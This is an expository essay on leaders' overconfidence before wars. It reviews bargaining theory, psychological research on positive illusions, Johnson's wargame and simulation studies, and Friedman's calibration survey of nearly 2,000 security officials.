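# Overconfidence in leaders' decisions for war, and what powerful AI would do to it

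## What it means to overrate one's own side

Overconfidence about war is a leader's belief that their own side is more likely to win, or will win sooner or with fewer losses, than the facts warrant. Historians and political scientists have long suspected that it helps cause wars. Much of the evidence comes from psychologists, who mostly tested people with no connection to war. If the suspicion is right, overconfidence also matters for leaders who come to command powerful artificial intelligence (AI), which could give them both better forecasts and more reason to feel strong.

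In *The Causes of War*, the historian Geoffrey Blainey (1973) studied more than two centuries of conflict and found that opposing leaders who chose war usually held expectations that could not both come true. Each side expected to defeat the other, or one expected to win and the other expected at least to avoid defeat. In a passage that the Hoover Institution quotes, he concluded that war is highly likely when two nations disagree over something vital and both expect to win easily. He considered war unlikely when neither is confident, or when they expect victory only after long fighting.

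War is expensive, so it is puzzling that states fight instead of settling. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) sets out the standard reasoning. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. One has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker, so both would prefer any settlement that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. Now suppose each state believes it has a 65% chance of winning. Each values war at 55 and will accept no less in a settlement, but two shares of 55 add up to more than 100, so no settlement can satisfy both.

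Two rivals who each see a 65% chance of victory cannot both be right, because their chances cannot add up to more than 100%. Together they have overestimated by 30 points, but we can't tell from the sum how much of the error belongs to each. If the real odds are even, both are 15 points too high. If one of them really has a 65% chance, the other has 35% and is 30 points too high. Such mistakes do not always lead to war. If each side expected losses from fighting equal to 20% of the value of what is in dispute, each would settle for a 45% share, and a deal would still be possible.

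An unbiased state can also misjudge its chances if it lacks information that its rival has. Suppose the challenger in a dispute has a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and 40% if it is weak, and only the challenger knows which. The defender thinks the two are equally likely, so it puts its own chance at 45%. A strong challenger correctly puts its chance at 70%, and the two estimates add up to 115%. If the disputed prize is worth 100 and war would cost each side 10, the defender can ensure peace by conceding 60 and keeping 40. If it offers only 30, it keeps 70 when the challenger is weak and fights a war worth 20 to it when the challenger is strong, for an average of 45. The smaller offer is better on average, but it leads to war when the challenger is strong, even though neither side has reasoned badly. Some theorists deny that optimism on both sides can lead rational states to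 war. Slantchev and Tarar reply that the model behind this denial lets one state impose peace on another that prefers war.

### Positive illusions

The psychological explanation is that people's errors about themselves lean upwards. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, gathered the research on this tendency under the name "positive illusions". By an illusion they meant a lasting pattern of error with a particular direction, as distinct from an occasional slip, and they described three:

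- People hold too favourable a view of themselves. They remember success better than failure, take more credit for good outcomes than for bad ones, and treat the things they do badly as unimportant.
- They exaggerate their control over events, to the point of feeling that they have more influence over dice when they throw the dice themselves.
- They are too optimistic about the future. Most rate themselves likelier than their peers to get a good salary, and less likely to have a car accident or fall ill.

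Much of the evidence came from experiments on college students, though all three illusions had turned up in other groups too. The same review also reported that people rate their own group above others even when experimenters have given them almost no reason to feel part of it. That finding may matter more for war than the illusions do.

A flattering belief may of course be true. Where an objective result exists, such as a score that the experimenter has given the participant, psychologists can compare it with what the participant later recalls. Most qualities come with no score, and there the evidence lies in the group as a whole. When 94% of the faculty at the University of Nebraska rated themselves above-average teachers, many of them must have been wrong, even if nobody could say which ones. (Strictly, most people can beat an average if a few very bad performers drag it down. No more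 than half can beat the median, so questions about percentile rank give the cleaner test.)

*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) provides the best recent measure of this effect. It pooled 291 samples from 124 articles, with more than 950,000 participants, and found that people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their average peer, a substantial effect. It found little sign that journals had published only the favourable results. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities, and larger among European-Americans than among East Asians. Both differences call for caution in applying the result to leaders' judgments of military strength, since these are mainly judgments of ability and leaders come from every culture. A biased person can also be well informed. For example, a general who overrates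 all his divisions may still rank them in the right order.

Critics have mostly attacked Taylor and Brown's further claim that positive illusions are good for mental health. Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, reviewed the logic and the studies and judged the claim unproven. Taylor and Brown (1994) complained in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* that their critics had concentrated on three pages that dealt only with how common the illusions are. Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, combined 299 samples and found that people with inflated self-views do report more satisfaction and less depression. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objected on his blog, Replication Index, that most such studies compare one self-rating with another, so anyone who answers generously will score high on both.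 He and Hyunji Kim had students and both their parents in 458 families rate one another's well-being, and found no significant link between inflated self-views and the well-being on which all three raters agreed.

That dispute is still open. The argument about war depends on the illusions being common, not on how the dispute is resolved, and the evidence that they are common is much stronger.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

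"Overconfidence" covers three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated.

Overestimation means rating one's own ability or chance of success higher than the facts warrant, like a student who thinks she got five answers right when she got three. French faith in the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that German armies went around in 1940, is a military example. Overplacement means wrongly rating oneself above others. American leaders made this mistake when they went to war in Vietnam without heeding the French army's defeat there. Christopher Shea used both military examples in his *New York Times Magazine* review of Dominic Johnson's *Overconfidence and War* (2004).

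Overprecision is being more certain of one's judgments than their accuracy warrants. Psychologists test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains, say, the length of the Nile. The ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, said a war in Iraq could last five days, five weeks or five months. Polo recalls in *Follow the Hawk* that Rumsfeld added that "it certainly won't last any longer than that". Although his range was wide, he was far too sure of its upper end.

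The distinction matters because overestimation tends to occur on hard tasks and overplacement on easy ones. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand, especially their guesses about others. Suppose a student expects scores of 5 out of 10 on a quiz. If the quiz is hard and everyone gets 2, she might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others, overestimating her own score but placing herself below them. If it is easy and everyone gets 9, she might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others, underestimating her own score but wrongly placing herself above them.

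This makes it harder to apply laboratory findings directly to war. Victory depends on beating someone else, and people tend to be pessimistic about their chances of doing so in difficult contests. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, participants gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. This pattern suggests that leaders overrate themselves against an enemy mainly when they think the war will be easy, which fits Blainey's emphasis on the expectation of easy victory. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three errors and shows no such reversal.

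It is also unclear whether overconfidence is a fixed trait. Li (2024) compared the same participants on baseball forecasts, abstract puzzles and guesses of people's weight, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across tasks, though overprecision might be. A politician who misjudged an election may therefore still judge a war soundly.

### From individual illusions to wars

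Johnson, drawing on evolutionary biology and psychology, argues that individuals' positive illusions affect the decisions of states. In his account, leaders overestimate themselves and underestimate their adversaries, so they use force when the odds do not justify it. He suggests that natural selection may have favoured this tendency because confident fighters fought harder or bluffed better, and that it has become dangerous under modern conditions.

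As evidence, Johnson compares two crises that ended in war (1914 and Vietnam) with two that did not (the Munich crisis of 1938, over Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962). He finds strong positive illusions in the two that became wars, and argues that weaker ones helped leaders towards peace in the others. Including crises that ended peacefully is a strength of the design, since a study of wars alone could not show whether confidence made any difference. But four cases are few, they differ in many other ways, and Johnson knew how each had ended when he judged how confident its leaders had been.

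In a 2007 article, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed the biases that forty years of research had uncovered and reported that "All the biases in our list favor hawks" (quoted in Opinio Juris, *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win*, 2007). In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), they developed the idea for seven biases. They ask the reader to imagine a leader with a hawk and a dove as advisers, and argue that the biases make the hawk sound more persuasive than he deserves to.

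Only one of the seven biases, positive illusions, concerns the strength of one's own side. Most of the others distort a leader's view of the enemy or of a possible deal. People attribute an opponent's hostile acts to his character and overlook the pressures on him. They see their own concessions as losses, which weigh more than equal gains. They also think less of an offer because of who made it. Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by their own government lower when experimenters told them it came from the Palestinians. And people facing a certain loss prefer to gamble. Most would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for sure. This preference helps explain why the losing side fights on even when it has no illusions about its strength.

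It is doubtful that the list as a whole leans towards war. The journalist Matthew Continetti replied to the original article that doves make the same errors, taking an enemy's mildness at face value just as hawks take his hostility. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, on his blog Bet On It, wanted Kahneman and Renshon to check whether each bias on their list could also favour doves. They partly agree, conceding that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiations and that many politicians in the 1930s wrongly excused Hitler's conduct as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles. They call their pattern a chance observation, "not … a general and exceptionless claim". The case for overconfidence about one's own strength survives these objections better than the claim about hawks in general, because it rests on one well-measured tendency rather than a count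 of the biases on a list.

### How to tell error from bad luck

Suppose a leader puts the chance of victory at 70%, goes to war and loses. He may only have been unlucky, because a sound estimate of 70% allows for defeat three times in ten. The defeat is some evidence that he was overconfident, but far from proof. If his real chance had been 40%, defeat would have been twice as likely (60% rather than 30%), so the loss doubles the odds that the chance was 40% rather than 70%.

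A set of forecasts is much better evidence of overconfidence than a single forecast. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predictions come true. Leaders who say 70% are well calibrated if they win about seven wars in ten. Four or fewer wins in ten would suggest overconfidence, since well-calibrated leaders would do that badly only about one time in twenty, and forty wins in a hundred would be conclusive. Kahneman and Renshon give the example of people who start small firms, who typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, while about a third succeed. As a group, these founders were plainly overconfident, although no single bankruptcy proves that its founder was.

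The Brier score measures such a record by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 after a victory (0.3 squared) and 0.49 after a defeat (0.7 squared). Leaders who always say 70% and win 70% of their wars average 0.21. If they win only 40%, they average 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. The score also rewards forecasters for giving higher chances to the wars that are won than to those that are lost. Calibration alone does not capture this, because a forecaster who gives every war the same long-run average chance of victory can be perfectly calibrated.

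Researchers have tested nearly 2,000 security officials on their certainty, but heads of government rarely leave a record that can be scored. Few state a probability, and few start more than one or two wars. Historians have to work from single cases, where hindsight distorts their judgment. Once people know how a decision turned out, the signs that pointed that way look more obvious than they were. Kahneman and Renshon offer the verdict of history as one standard of unbiased judgment, though it is the standard that hindsight affects most. For example, they write that American leaders in 1950 should have seen that a march to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, would look threatening to China. That is easier to say now that we know the advance brought China into the war. Their better evidence, which partly avoids this problem, is a warning that American leaders could have weighed at the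 time. Beijing had already said it would intervene if foreign troops crossed the 38th parallel.

Even perfect records of what leaders believed would give us a skewed sample, because we can only study the wars that somebody was optimistic enough to start. Suppose that in each of ninety crises a possible attacker has an even chance of winning. Thirty leaders put their chance at 35%, thirty at 50% and thirty at 65%, so their average estimate is correct. If only those who say 65% attack, historians will find thirty wars, all begun by leaders who overrated their chances, even though leaders in general did not. The attackers will lose about half of these wars. Slantchev and Tarar's bargaining model produces a similar pattern among rational states, since war breaks out in it only when both sides are optimistic. We would therefore expect Blainey's finding that leaders are hopeful on the eve of war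 whether or not leaders in general are biased.

To separate the two possibilities, researchers also need to know what people expected in crises that stayed peaceful. Johnson uses two such crises, Munich and Cuba. Researchers can collect many more cases in an experiment, where they can ask every player for a forecast before anyone decides whether to attack. Johnson and several colleagues did this with a war game in 2006.

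## A war game played by volunteers in 2006

Johnson, the political scientist Rose McDermott and several colleagues published the experiment as *Overconfidence in Wargames*. They recruited about 200 volunteers and made each one the leader of a fictional country in a dispute with another. Roxanne Khamsi described the rules in a *New Scientist* report that Daily Kos reposted. Players faced each other anonymously and could build up their armed forces, negotiate to trade diamonds for extra resources, or go to war. Military spending improved a player's chances in battle, but luck also mattered. A player earned $10 for winning, either by amassing the most wealth or by defeating the opponent in war.

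Before the game, each of the 200 volunteers predicted their final rank. Players who went to war against an opponent who had not attacked them had predicted, on average, that they would finish about 60th, compared with about 75th for those who avoided war.

Ranks from 1 to 200 average 100.5, so accurate predictions would have averaged about 100. Both groups expected to do much better, and the players as a whole placed themselves at least 25 places too high on average. A selection effect could make attackers look overconfident even if leaders in general were not, but it can't explain why the players as a whole were overconfident. On average, attackers expected to rank only 15 places higher than the other players did, so many confident players probably kept the peace.

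Superior skill did not justify the attackers' hopes either. "Those who expected to do best tended to do worst," the researchers said. Random guesses would have had no connection with the results, so a negative connection suggests that confidence, or something that went with it, led people to play badly. Unprovoked wars are the obvious possible cause, though the correlation cannot prove it.

*Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) later summarized the results as showing that men overrated their chances of success and women did not. This complicates the main finding, because if men are both more confident and more warlike, confidence and attacks will be correlated in a mixed group even if neither causes the other.

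### Testosterone

Testosterone, which biologists associate with dominance and competition, could explain the difference. The researchers measured it in the players' saliva and found that, within each sex, players with more testosterone did not expect to rank higher.

It was important to look at each sex separately. *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game* (McDermott, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) reported that men had around five times as much testosterone as women, so anything men do more often will be correlated with testosterone in a mixed group, whether or not the hormone causes it. Players with more testosterone were more aggressive, but men were also much more likely than women to take aggressive action, and the researchers could not separate the hormone's effect from that of other differences between the sexes. The men were also more likely to lose the fights they got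 into.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by giving some men testosterone and others a placebo. *Exogenous Testosterone Rapidly Increases Aggressive Behavior in Dominant and Impulsive Men* reports such a trial with 121 men, who then played a game that measures how aggressively people respond to provocation. Testosterone made no difference overall. It increased aggression only among men with dominant or impulsive personalities, which some heads of government may have. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* reports a larger trial that found no effect on any of eight measures, including risk aversion and willingness to compete.

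Other researchers have looked for an effect of testosterone before birth, using the relative length of the index and ring fingers as a rough marker of exposure. Neyse, Bosworth and colleagues (2016), in *Overconfidence, Incentives and Digit Ratio*, found that men with signs of high exposure were more overconfident about their score on a reasoning test when no money was at stake, but less overconfident when money was at stake. *Self-confidence, Overconfidence and Prenatal Testosterone Exposure* links overconfidence in men to signs of low exposure. These results are so inconsistent that they give little reason to attribute leaders' overconfidence to their hormones.

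### Three crises on paper

People who play a competitive game for money may attack simply because they want to win. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson and colleagues therefore replaced the game with written crisis scenarios. In May 2007 they asked 130 men at the University of California, Santa Barbara, most of them students, what they would do as president of the United States. In one scenario, Palestinian hijackers had forced an airliner to land in Saudi Arabia. In another, the Taliban were threatening to retake Kabul. In the third, a newly elected socialist in Latin America had nationalised American companies, and a friendly general wanted help with a coup.

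In each crisis, participants could make a concession, negotiate or take military action, such as storming the aircraft. The researchers stressed in the instructions that there was no right answer. After choosing, participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely their policy was to succeed. The researchers gave 0 points for a concession, 1 for negotiating and 2 for an attack, which gave each man a total aggression score between 0 and 6.

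Participants negotiated in 56% of cases, attacked in 34% and conceded in 10%. The men who chose more aggressive policies were also more confident that they would work. The correlation was modest (0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). Roughly, of two participants who differed in both respects, the more confident one was also the more aggressive six times in ten. The link was clear in the Afghan and Latin American crises but weak and statistically insignificant in the hijacking. Scores on a general optimism questionnaire did not predict aggression at all, so confidence in the particular policy mattered, not an optimistic temperament.

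Politics predicted aggression better than confidence did. The correlation between conservative views and aggression was 0.31, and Republicans were both more aggressive and more confident than Democrats. Within each party, the link between confidence and aggression almost vanished. It was strong only among the 33 independents. Confidence still predicted aggression when the researchers controlled for political ideology and nine personality traits, but the result was only marginally significant when they controlled for party instead.

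The study also measured confidence rather than overconfidence, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can know whether an imaginary raid would have succeeded. The Afghan crisis comes closest to a test of overconfidence. Its text said that pessimistic Pentagon strategists saw only "a slim hope for success", yet 43% of participants chose to attack.

Sensible caution could also explain the correlation. A failed attack kills people, so a president would want better odds before ordering one than before opening talks. This alone would make the attackers more confident on average. Johnson and colleagues reply that concessions may do just as much harm in the long run, and that Republicans tended to be more confident than Democrats even when both chose the same policy. But none of those differences was statistically significant, and a difference between parties does not explain why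 attackers were confident. Participants also rated their confidence after choosing a policy, so some may have become more confident to justify their choice. The researchers answer that this would have raised everyone's confidence, whatever their choice. That is reasonable, though people may feel more need to justify a bombing campaign than a negotiation.

Overall, the 2006 game is the better evidence because its players made their forecasts before they acted, and the researchers could compare those forecasts with the results.

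### Does overconfidence pay?

It is odd that overconfidence is so common if overconfident players do badly. Johnson argues that overconfidence is often an advantage, or once was. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) tested this idea in *Fortune Favours the Bold* with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple actors follow fixed rules.

The simulated world is a grid of 900 provinces, divided at first among 50 states. Each state has a fixed confidence factor, α. A state with real resources R acts as if it had α × R, so a state with α = 2 acts as if it were twice as strong as it is. A state with α = 1 is unbiased, and one with a lower α underrates itself. The median α at the start is 1. Every state knows its rivals' real strength. Otherwise, overconfident states could frighten others into giving way, and their success would be automatic.

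The simulation then repeats five steps:

1. Each state collects one unit of resources from every province it owns.
2. It calculates its chance of defeating each neighbour, using its own biased estimate of its strength. It attacks the neighbour it has the best chance of beating, as long as that chance exceeds a threshold, normally 50%.
3. It divides its resources among all the wars it is fighting, including those that others have started.
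4. Real resources, together with luck, decide each war.
5. The winner takes one province from the loser. If the loser's capital falls, its other provinces become independent states with the same α.

An unbiased state with 100 units of resources would see that the odds are against it and not attack a neighbour with 150. A state with the same resources but α = 2 would act as if it had 200 units, attack, and probably lose. At the normal threshold, all the extra wars that overconfidence causes are against stronger opponents, so one would expect overconfident states to die out.

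Overconfident states took over instead. Johnson and colleagues ran the simulation with 162 combinations of settings, such as the size of the map, the number of states and how much strength decided wars. The median α at the end was above 1 in every combination, and averaged about 1.6. Moderately overconfident states did best, while those with an extremely high or low α did badly.

They give three reasons, the first of which they call the lottery effect. If ten bold states each fight three wars at even odds, about one of them will win all three, and its new provinces will give it the resources to win more. Most of the others will have gained little or lost ground, but the state that goes on to dominate the map will probably be a bold one.

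The next reason is that weak states attract several attackers at once. If two neighbours with 100 units each attack the state with 150, it can spare only 75 for each war, so both attackers have the advantage. Overconfident states attack more often, so they benefit more often from these accidental alliances.

The last reason depends on the threshold for attacking. If states attack only when they estimate at least a 75% chance of victory, for example, an unbiased state will pass up many wars it would probably have won. An overconfident state fights some of them, because overestimating its chances offsets the high threshold. When the threshold is below 50%, underconfident states do best.

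These results depend heavily on war doing little damage. In the basic model, a state that loses a war loses one province, and the fighting itself destroys nothing. When the researchers made fighting destroy resources on both sides, the advantage of overconfidence shrank, and it survived only while the damage stayed fairly low. The simulated states also cannot negotiate a settlement or form defensive alliances. Johnson and colleagues argue that such alliances are hard to organise because each member would like the others to do the fighting. But they accept that defensive alliances have formed against great threats, including Nazi Germany, and that these alliances would reduce the advantage of overconfidence.

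The model also probably does not show that false beliefs themselves benefit a state. A state with α = 2 attacks any neighbour less than twice as strong as itself. An unbiased state that knew the real odds would attack the same neighbours if its threshold for attacking were suitably lower. The simulation therefore shows that attacking often can benefit a state when wars use few resources. Johnson and colleagues say that overconfidence is a better way to produce frequent attacks than a taste for risk, because exaggerating by a fixed amount is a simple rule that needs less information. That may help explain why overconfidence evolved, but it gives a modern leader no reason to prefer the exaggeration to an accurate estimate.

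Finally, although the surviving bold states did well, many others perished along the way, and a government has only one country to risk. Johnson and colleagues think that the economic costs, nationalist insurgencies and foreign interventions of modern wars have probably removed the advantage of overconfidence.

In the same year, Johnson and the political scientist James Fowler reached a similar result with a simpler model, which Ahlstrom reported in the *Irish Times* article *He who dares wins*. Two rivals want the same prize, fighting over it is harmful, and neither is sure how strong the other is. An overconfident rival will sometimes claim a prize that the other does not contest, and so win it without a fight. This benefit can outweigh the harm from the fights it loses, provided the prize is valuable enough. According to Discover's *Overestimating Your Own Abilities May Be an Evolutionary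 Boost*, the researchers compared overconfidence to our craving for calories, which helped early humans but can harm people now. They did not expect large, complex societies to benefit as individuals might. When the University of Edinburgh, where Johnson then worked, announced the findings, it gave the 2003 Iraq war as an example of extreme overconfidence backfiring.

### Washington and the rational robots

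Johnson later took a more positive view of overconfidence. In *Strategic Instincts*, Johnson (2020) argues that biases such as overconfidence, which he still attributes to natural selection, can help leaders even today. They may raise a leader's ambitions, deter rivals, attract allies and keep a country fighting when it would otherwise give up. He complains that scholars look for biases mainly in disasters and seldom ask how they contributed to successes.

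According to the review in Ethical Systems, *Can Geopolitical Decision-Making Benefit from a Little Bias?*, Johnson's main example of useful overconfidence is George Washington. The Americans lost most of their battles against the British and struggled to keep an army in the field. Johnson believes Washington's great confidence kept the revolution going and led to his daring raid across the Delaware River in 1776.

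Washington's example shows that a confident leader can win against the odds, but it is weaker evidence that overconfidence is good policy. He is famous because he won, and a fair test would also count the confident rebels whose revolts failed. He may also have known how poor his chances were and thought independence worth the gamble, which would make him brave rather than overconfident.

Johnson also appeals to error management theory, which holds that a bias can be useful when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Fire alarms are very sensitive, for example, because a missed fire can kill, while a false alarm is only a nuisance. But the engineer who designs a fire alarm can know that most of its alarms will be false and still want people to leave the building when it sounds. A leader can likewise take a bold course without overestimating the odds of success, if the prize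 is large enough or inaction is dangerous enough.

This bears on Johnson's claim that we should not want to replace our leaders with "perfectly rational robots" even if we could. An unbiased machine could still recommend a long shot when the stakes justified one, but it might lack the sincere conviction that inspires an army or makes a threat believable. The biologist Robert Trivers has argued that people deceive others better when they have first deceived themselves, which is the best argument for holding a false belief about one's own strength. The 2011 simulation does not test this argument, because its simulated states always detect a bluff.

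Johnson acknowledges that confidence can turn into hubris, and one chapter of the book is about the limits of useful biases. He accepts that overconfidence would normally endanger both the United States and China as tension between them rises, but suggests that it could also help the United States preserve its position. Ethical Systems' reviewer objected that most of the psychological research behind the book comes from North Americans and western Europeans. Johnson also offers no clear way to tell beforehand whether a given amount of overconfidence will help or harm, so a leader cannot use his argument to decide whether to fight.

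### Volunteers and heads of government

The 2006 volunteers were playing for $10, with no lives at stake, and their anonymity meant they had no reputation to defend. They also lacked the generals and intelligence agencies that might correct a leader's estimates, and the ambitious advisers who might inflate them. Any of these differences could make a real leader more or less overconfident than a volunteer, and we can't tell which from the game. In the 2007 crises, the researchers also told participants to act as themselves and not to imitate any particular leader.

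Heads of government are also unusual in that they have usually won a long series of contests, often against the odds. Something like the lottery effect may apply to their careers. If bold politicians enter more contests, the few who reach the top may be more overconfident than the people they govern. But experience may have taught them caution, and an experiment on students cannot show whether leaders are more overconfident than other people.

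In the game, ordinary people overrated their chances before any fighting began, and those who overrated them most were more likely to attack. This makes it harder to dismiss leaders' overconfidence as an invention of hindsight. Evidence from real officials also gives some support to laboratory findings about personality and the use of force. In the 1970s the political scientist Lloyd Etheredge found that American diplomats who were domineering towards their subordinates and families were more likely to favour threatening or using force in 49 past crises. He did not measure overconfidence, but Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that security officials share that bias with the public.

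## Nearly 2,000 security officials tested on their certainty

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested people much closer to real decisions than the volunteers of 2006. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 students at four colleges for senior officials: the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. The students came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. About three-quarters were serving military officers, and the rest worked in foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government. In most cohorts more than 90% of the students took part, so the results do not just reflect those most willing to take a survey.

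Each survey contained 30 to 40 statements, and the officials estimated the chance that each was true. Most statements were about present facts. For example, officials judged whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and whether Saudi Arabia exports more oil than all other countries together. About 2,500 of the 63,130 judgments were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, or whether Iraqi forces would retake Mosul within six months.

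### Too sure to benefit from what they knew

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, claiming complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman found this overprecision in all nineteen cohorts. Men and women did about equally badly, as did soldiers and civilians.

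The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, where lower is better. Answering 50% to every question would have given a score of 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. About one in six did worse than the expected score from choosing probabilities at random.

The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But their excessive certainty worsened their scores more than their knowledge improved them. On the statements they rated 90% likely, their average score was about 0.35. If they had said 57% each time, they would have scored about 0.245, slightly better than someone who claimed to know nothing. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

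Ordinary people did about as badly as the officials. Friedman compared the officials with 775 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who took the same survey as one War College class. In both groups, statements rated 80% likely were true 55% of the time. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, were much better calibrated. About 85% of the events they rated 95% likely happened, while only 62% of the statements the officials rated 95% likely were true. However, the volunteers answered different questions, and people are usually more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. For the same reason, an easier survey would probably have produced a figure higher than 57%.

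Officials seldom use percentages at work, so Friedman had some of them answer in the phrases that American intelligence agencies recommend. They were still overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts than on questions of fact, though the forecasts may have been harder.

A more serious objection is that nobody works as hard on a classroom survey as on a real decision. Friedman accepts this and treats the answers as a measure of intuition. He argues that intuition still matters because first impressions influence later analysis and top officials often decide without much analysis.

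### A bias towards "yes"

The officials' estimates were 33 points too high for statements they rated 90% likely, but only 22 points too low for those they rated 10% likely. They seemed more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. The wording of the questions could have caused this, for instance if the survey happened to include many false statements that sounded plausible.

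Friedman therefore wrote some questions in two opposite versions and randomly chose which one each official saw. For one question, some officials estimated the chances that Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two statements can't both be true, so the average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less to allow for a tie. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and they exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

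People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. They may also tend to agree with any statement in a survey. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but Friedman thinks either could affect government officials, who constantly have to judge whether claims are true.

He suggests that the bias helps explain several errors that scholars usually treat separately. One is threat inflation, in which officials become too certain of an ambiguous danger. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Asking only how likely it was that Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made that mistake easier to make. Another error is the mutual optimism that Blainey found before wars. If each government asks its staff "Will we win?", both may get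 an estimate that is too high.

A bias of this size would rarely cause a war by itself. If two rivals each put their chance of victory at 55%, their estimates add up to 110%, as the officials' answers did. That would rule out a settlement only if their combined losses from fighting were less than a tenth of the value of the prize. Some pairs of governments will have estimates much further apart than the average.

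The bias also depends on which outcome officials are asked about, and doesn't inherently favor their own country. Officials asked for the chance that an attack will fail would probably overestimate that too. A leader could test for this by asking one team for the chance of success and another for the chance of failure, then checking whether the answers add up to more than 100%. Friedman similarly recommends spreading the probability over several possible outcomes instead of judging one in isolation.

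### What two minutes of training achieved

Before taking the survey, 689 officials chosen at random spent an average of two minutes reading about how earlier participants had done. They saw a graph of those participants' overconfidence and read that almost all of those participants would have scored better with less certainty. These officials scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 others who had not seen the explanation.

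The improvement equaled a quarter of the standard deviation in the untrained group's scores, which is large for two minutes of training but still a modest gain in judgment. It closed only about two-fifths of the gap between 0.291 and 0.250, so trained officials still did worse on average than someone who always said 50%. The training made officials more cautious without teaching them anything about the world. Friedman estimates that greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement, as the average answer moved from 28 to 23 percentage points away from 50%. The same advice would have hurt the scores of officials who were already too cautious.

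It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, because the officials took the survey only once, immediately after the training. Friedman adds that students at a college may be unusually willing to learn. He still sees the result as evidence against realist theories of international politics, which usually assume that officials estimate uncertainty well because so much depends on it. If officials had already worked hard at this skill, two minutes of reading should not have helped them much. Every cohort told him that feedback on their accuracy was new to them. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts.

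### Why Canadian analysts were too cautious

Canadian government analysts are an exception, because their main fault was underconfidence. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that fifteen analysts of the Middle East and Africa had written for senior officials between 2005 and 2011. A typical forecast called it "very unlikely", or one chance in ten, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Changing every 75% to 90%, and every 90% to 100%, made their forecasts better calibrated.

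Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% estimate as closer to 60%, whether it is their own or somebody else's. Adjusting these Canadian forecasts that way would have made them much less accurate.

Easy questions might explain the difference, because an analyst who is right 94% of the time can be overconfident only by claiming more than 94% certainty on average. But Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts were more underconfident on the harder questions, the reverse of the usual pattern, and on the questions that mattered most to policy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a later study of 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and no evidence that easy topics were the main reason for it.

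The scoring may have made the analysts look somewhat more accurate than they were. The 2014 study left out forecasts that were too vague to express as a number and those whose outcome was unclear. But when Mandel and Barnes counted the vague forecasts as 50%, the Brier score rose only to 0.097.

They attribute the caution mainly to the way analysts work. Canadian analysts usually consulted other experts and had to defend each forecast to a manager, who had the final say. They knew that a mistake on an important question could have serious consequences. Officials taking Friedman's survey had a few minutes, no colleagues to consult and no one to answer to. He suggests that an organisation may correct its members' natural overconfidence, and even overcorrect it.

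Review cannot be the whole explanation, because American agencies have made overconfident forecasts despite it. Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) studied nearly 200 American assessments, written between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons. They came from National Intelligence Estimates, which a board of senior officials supervised. About 80% were correct overall, but the early ones were poor. Miller's online appendix shows that only 6 of the 14 judgments stated as certain in 1957 and 1958 proved true, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 onwards. In most of the early mistakes, the agencies wrongly expected countries such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany to seek a bomb.

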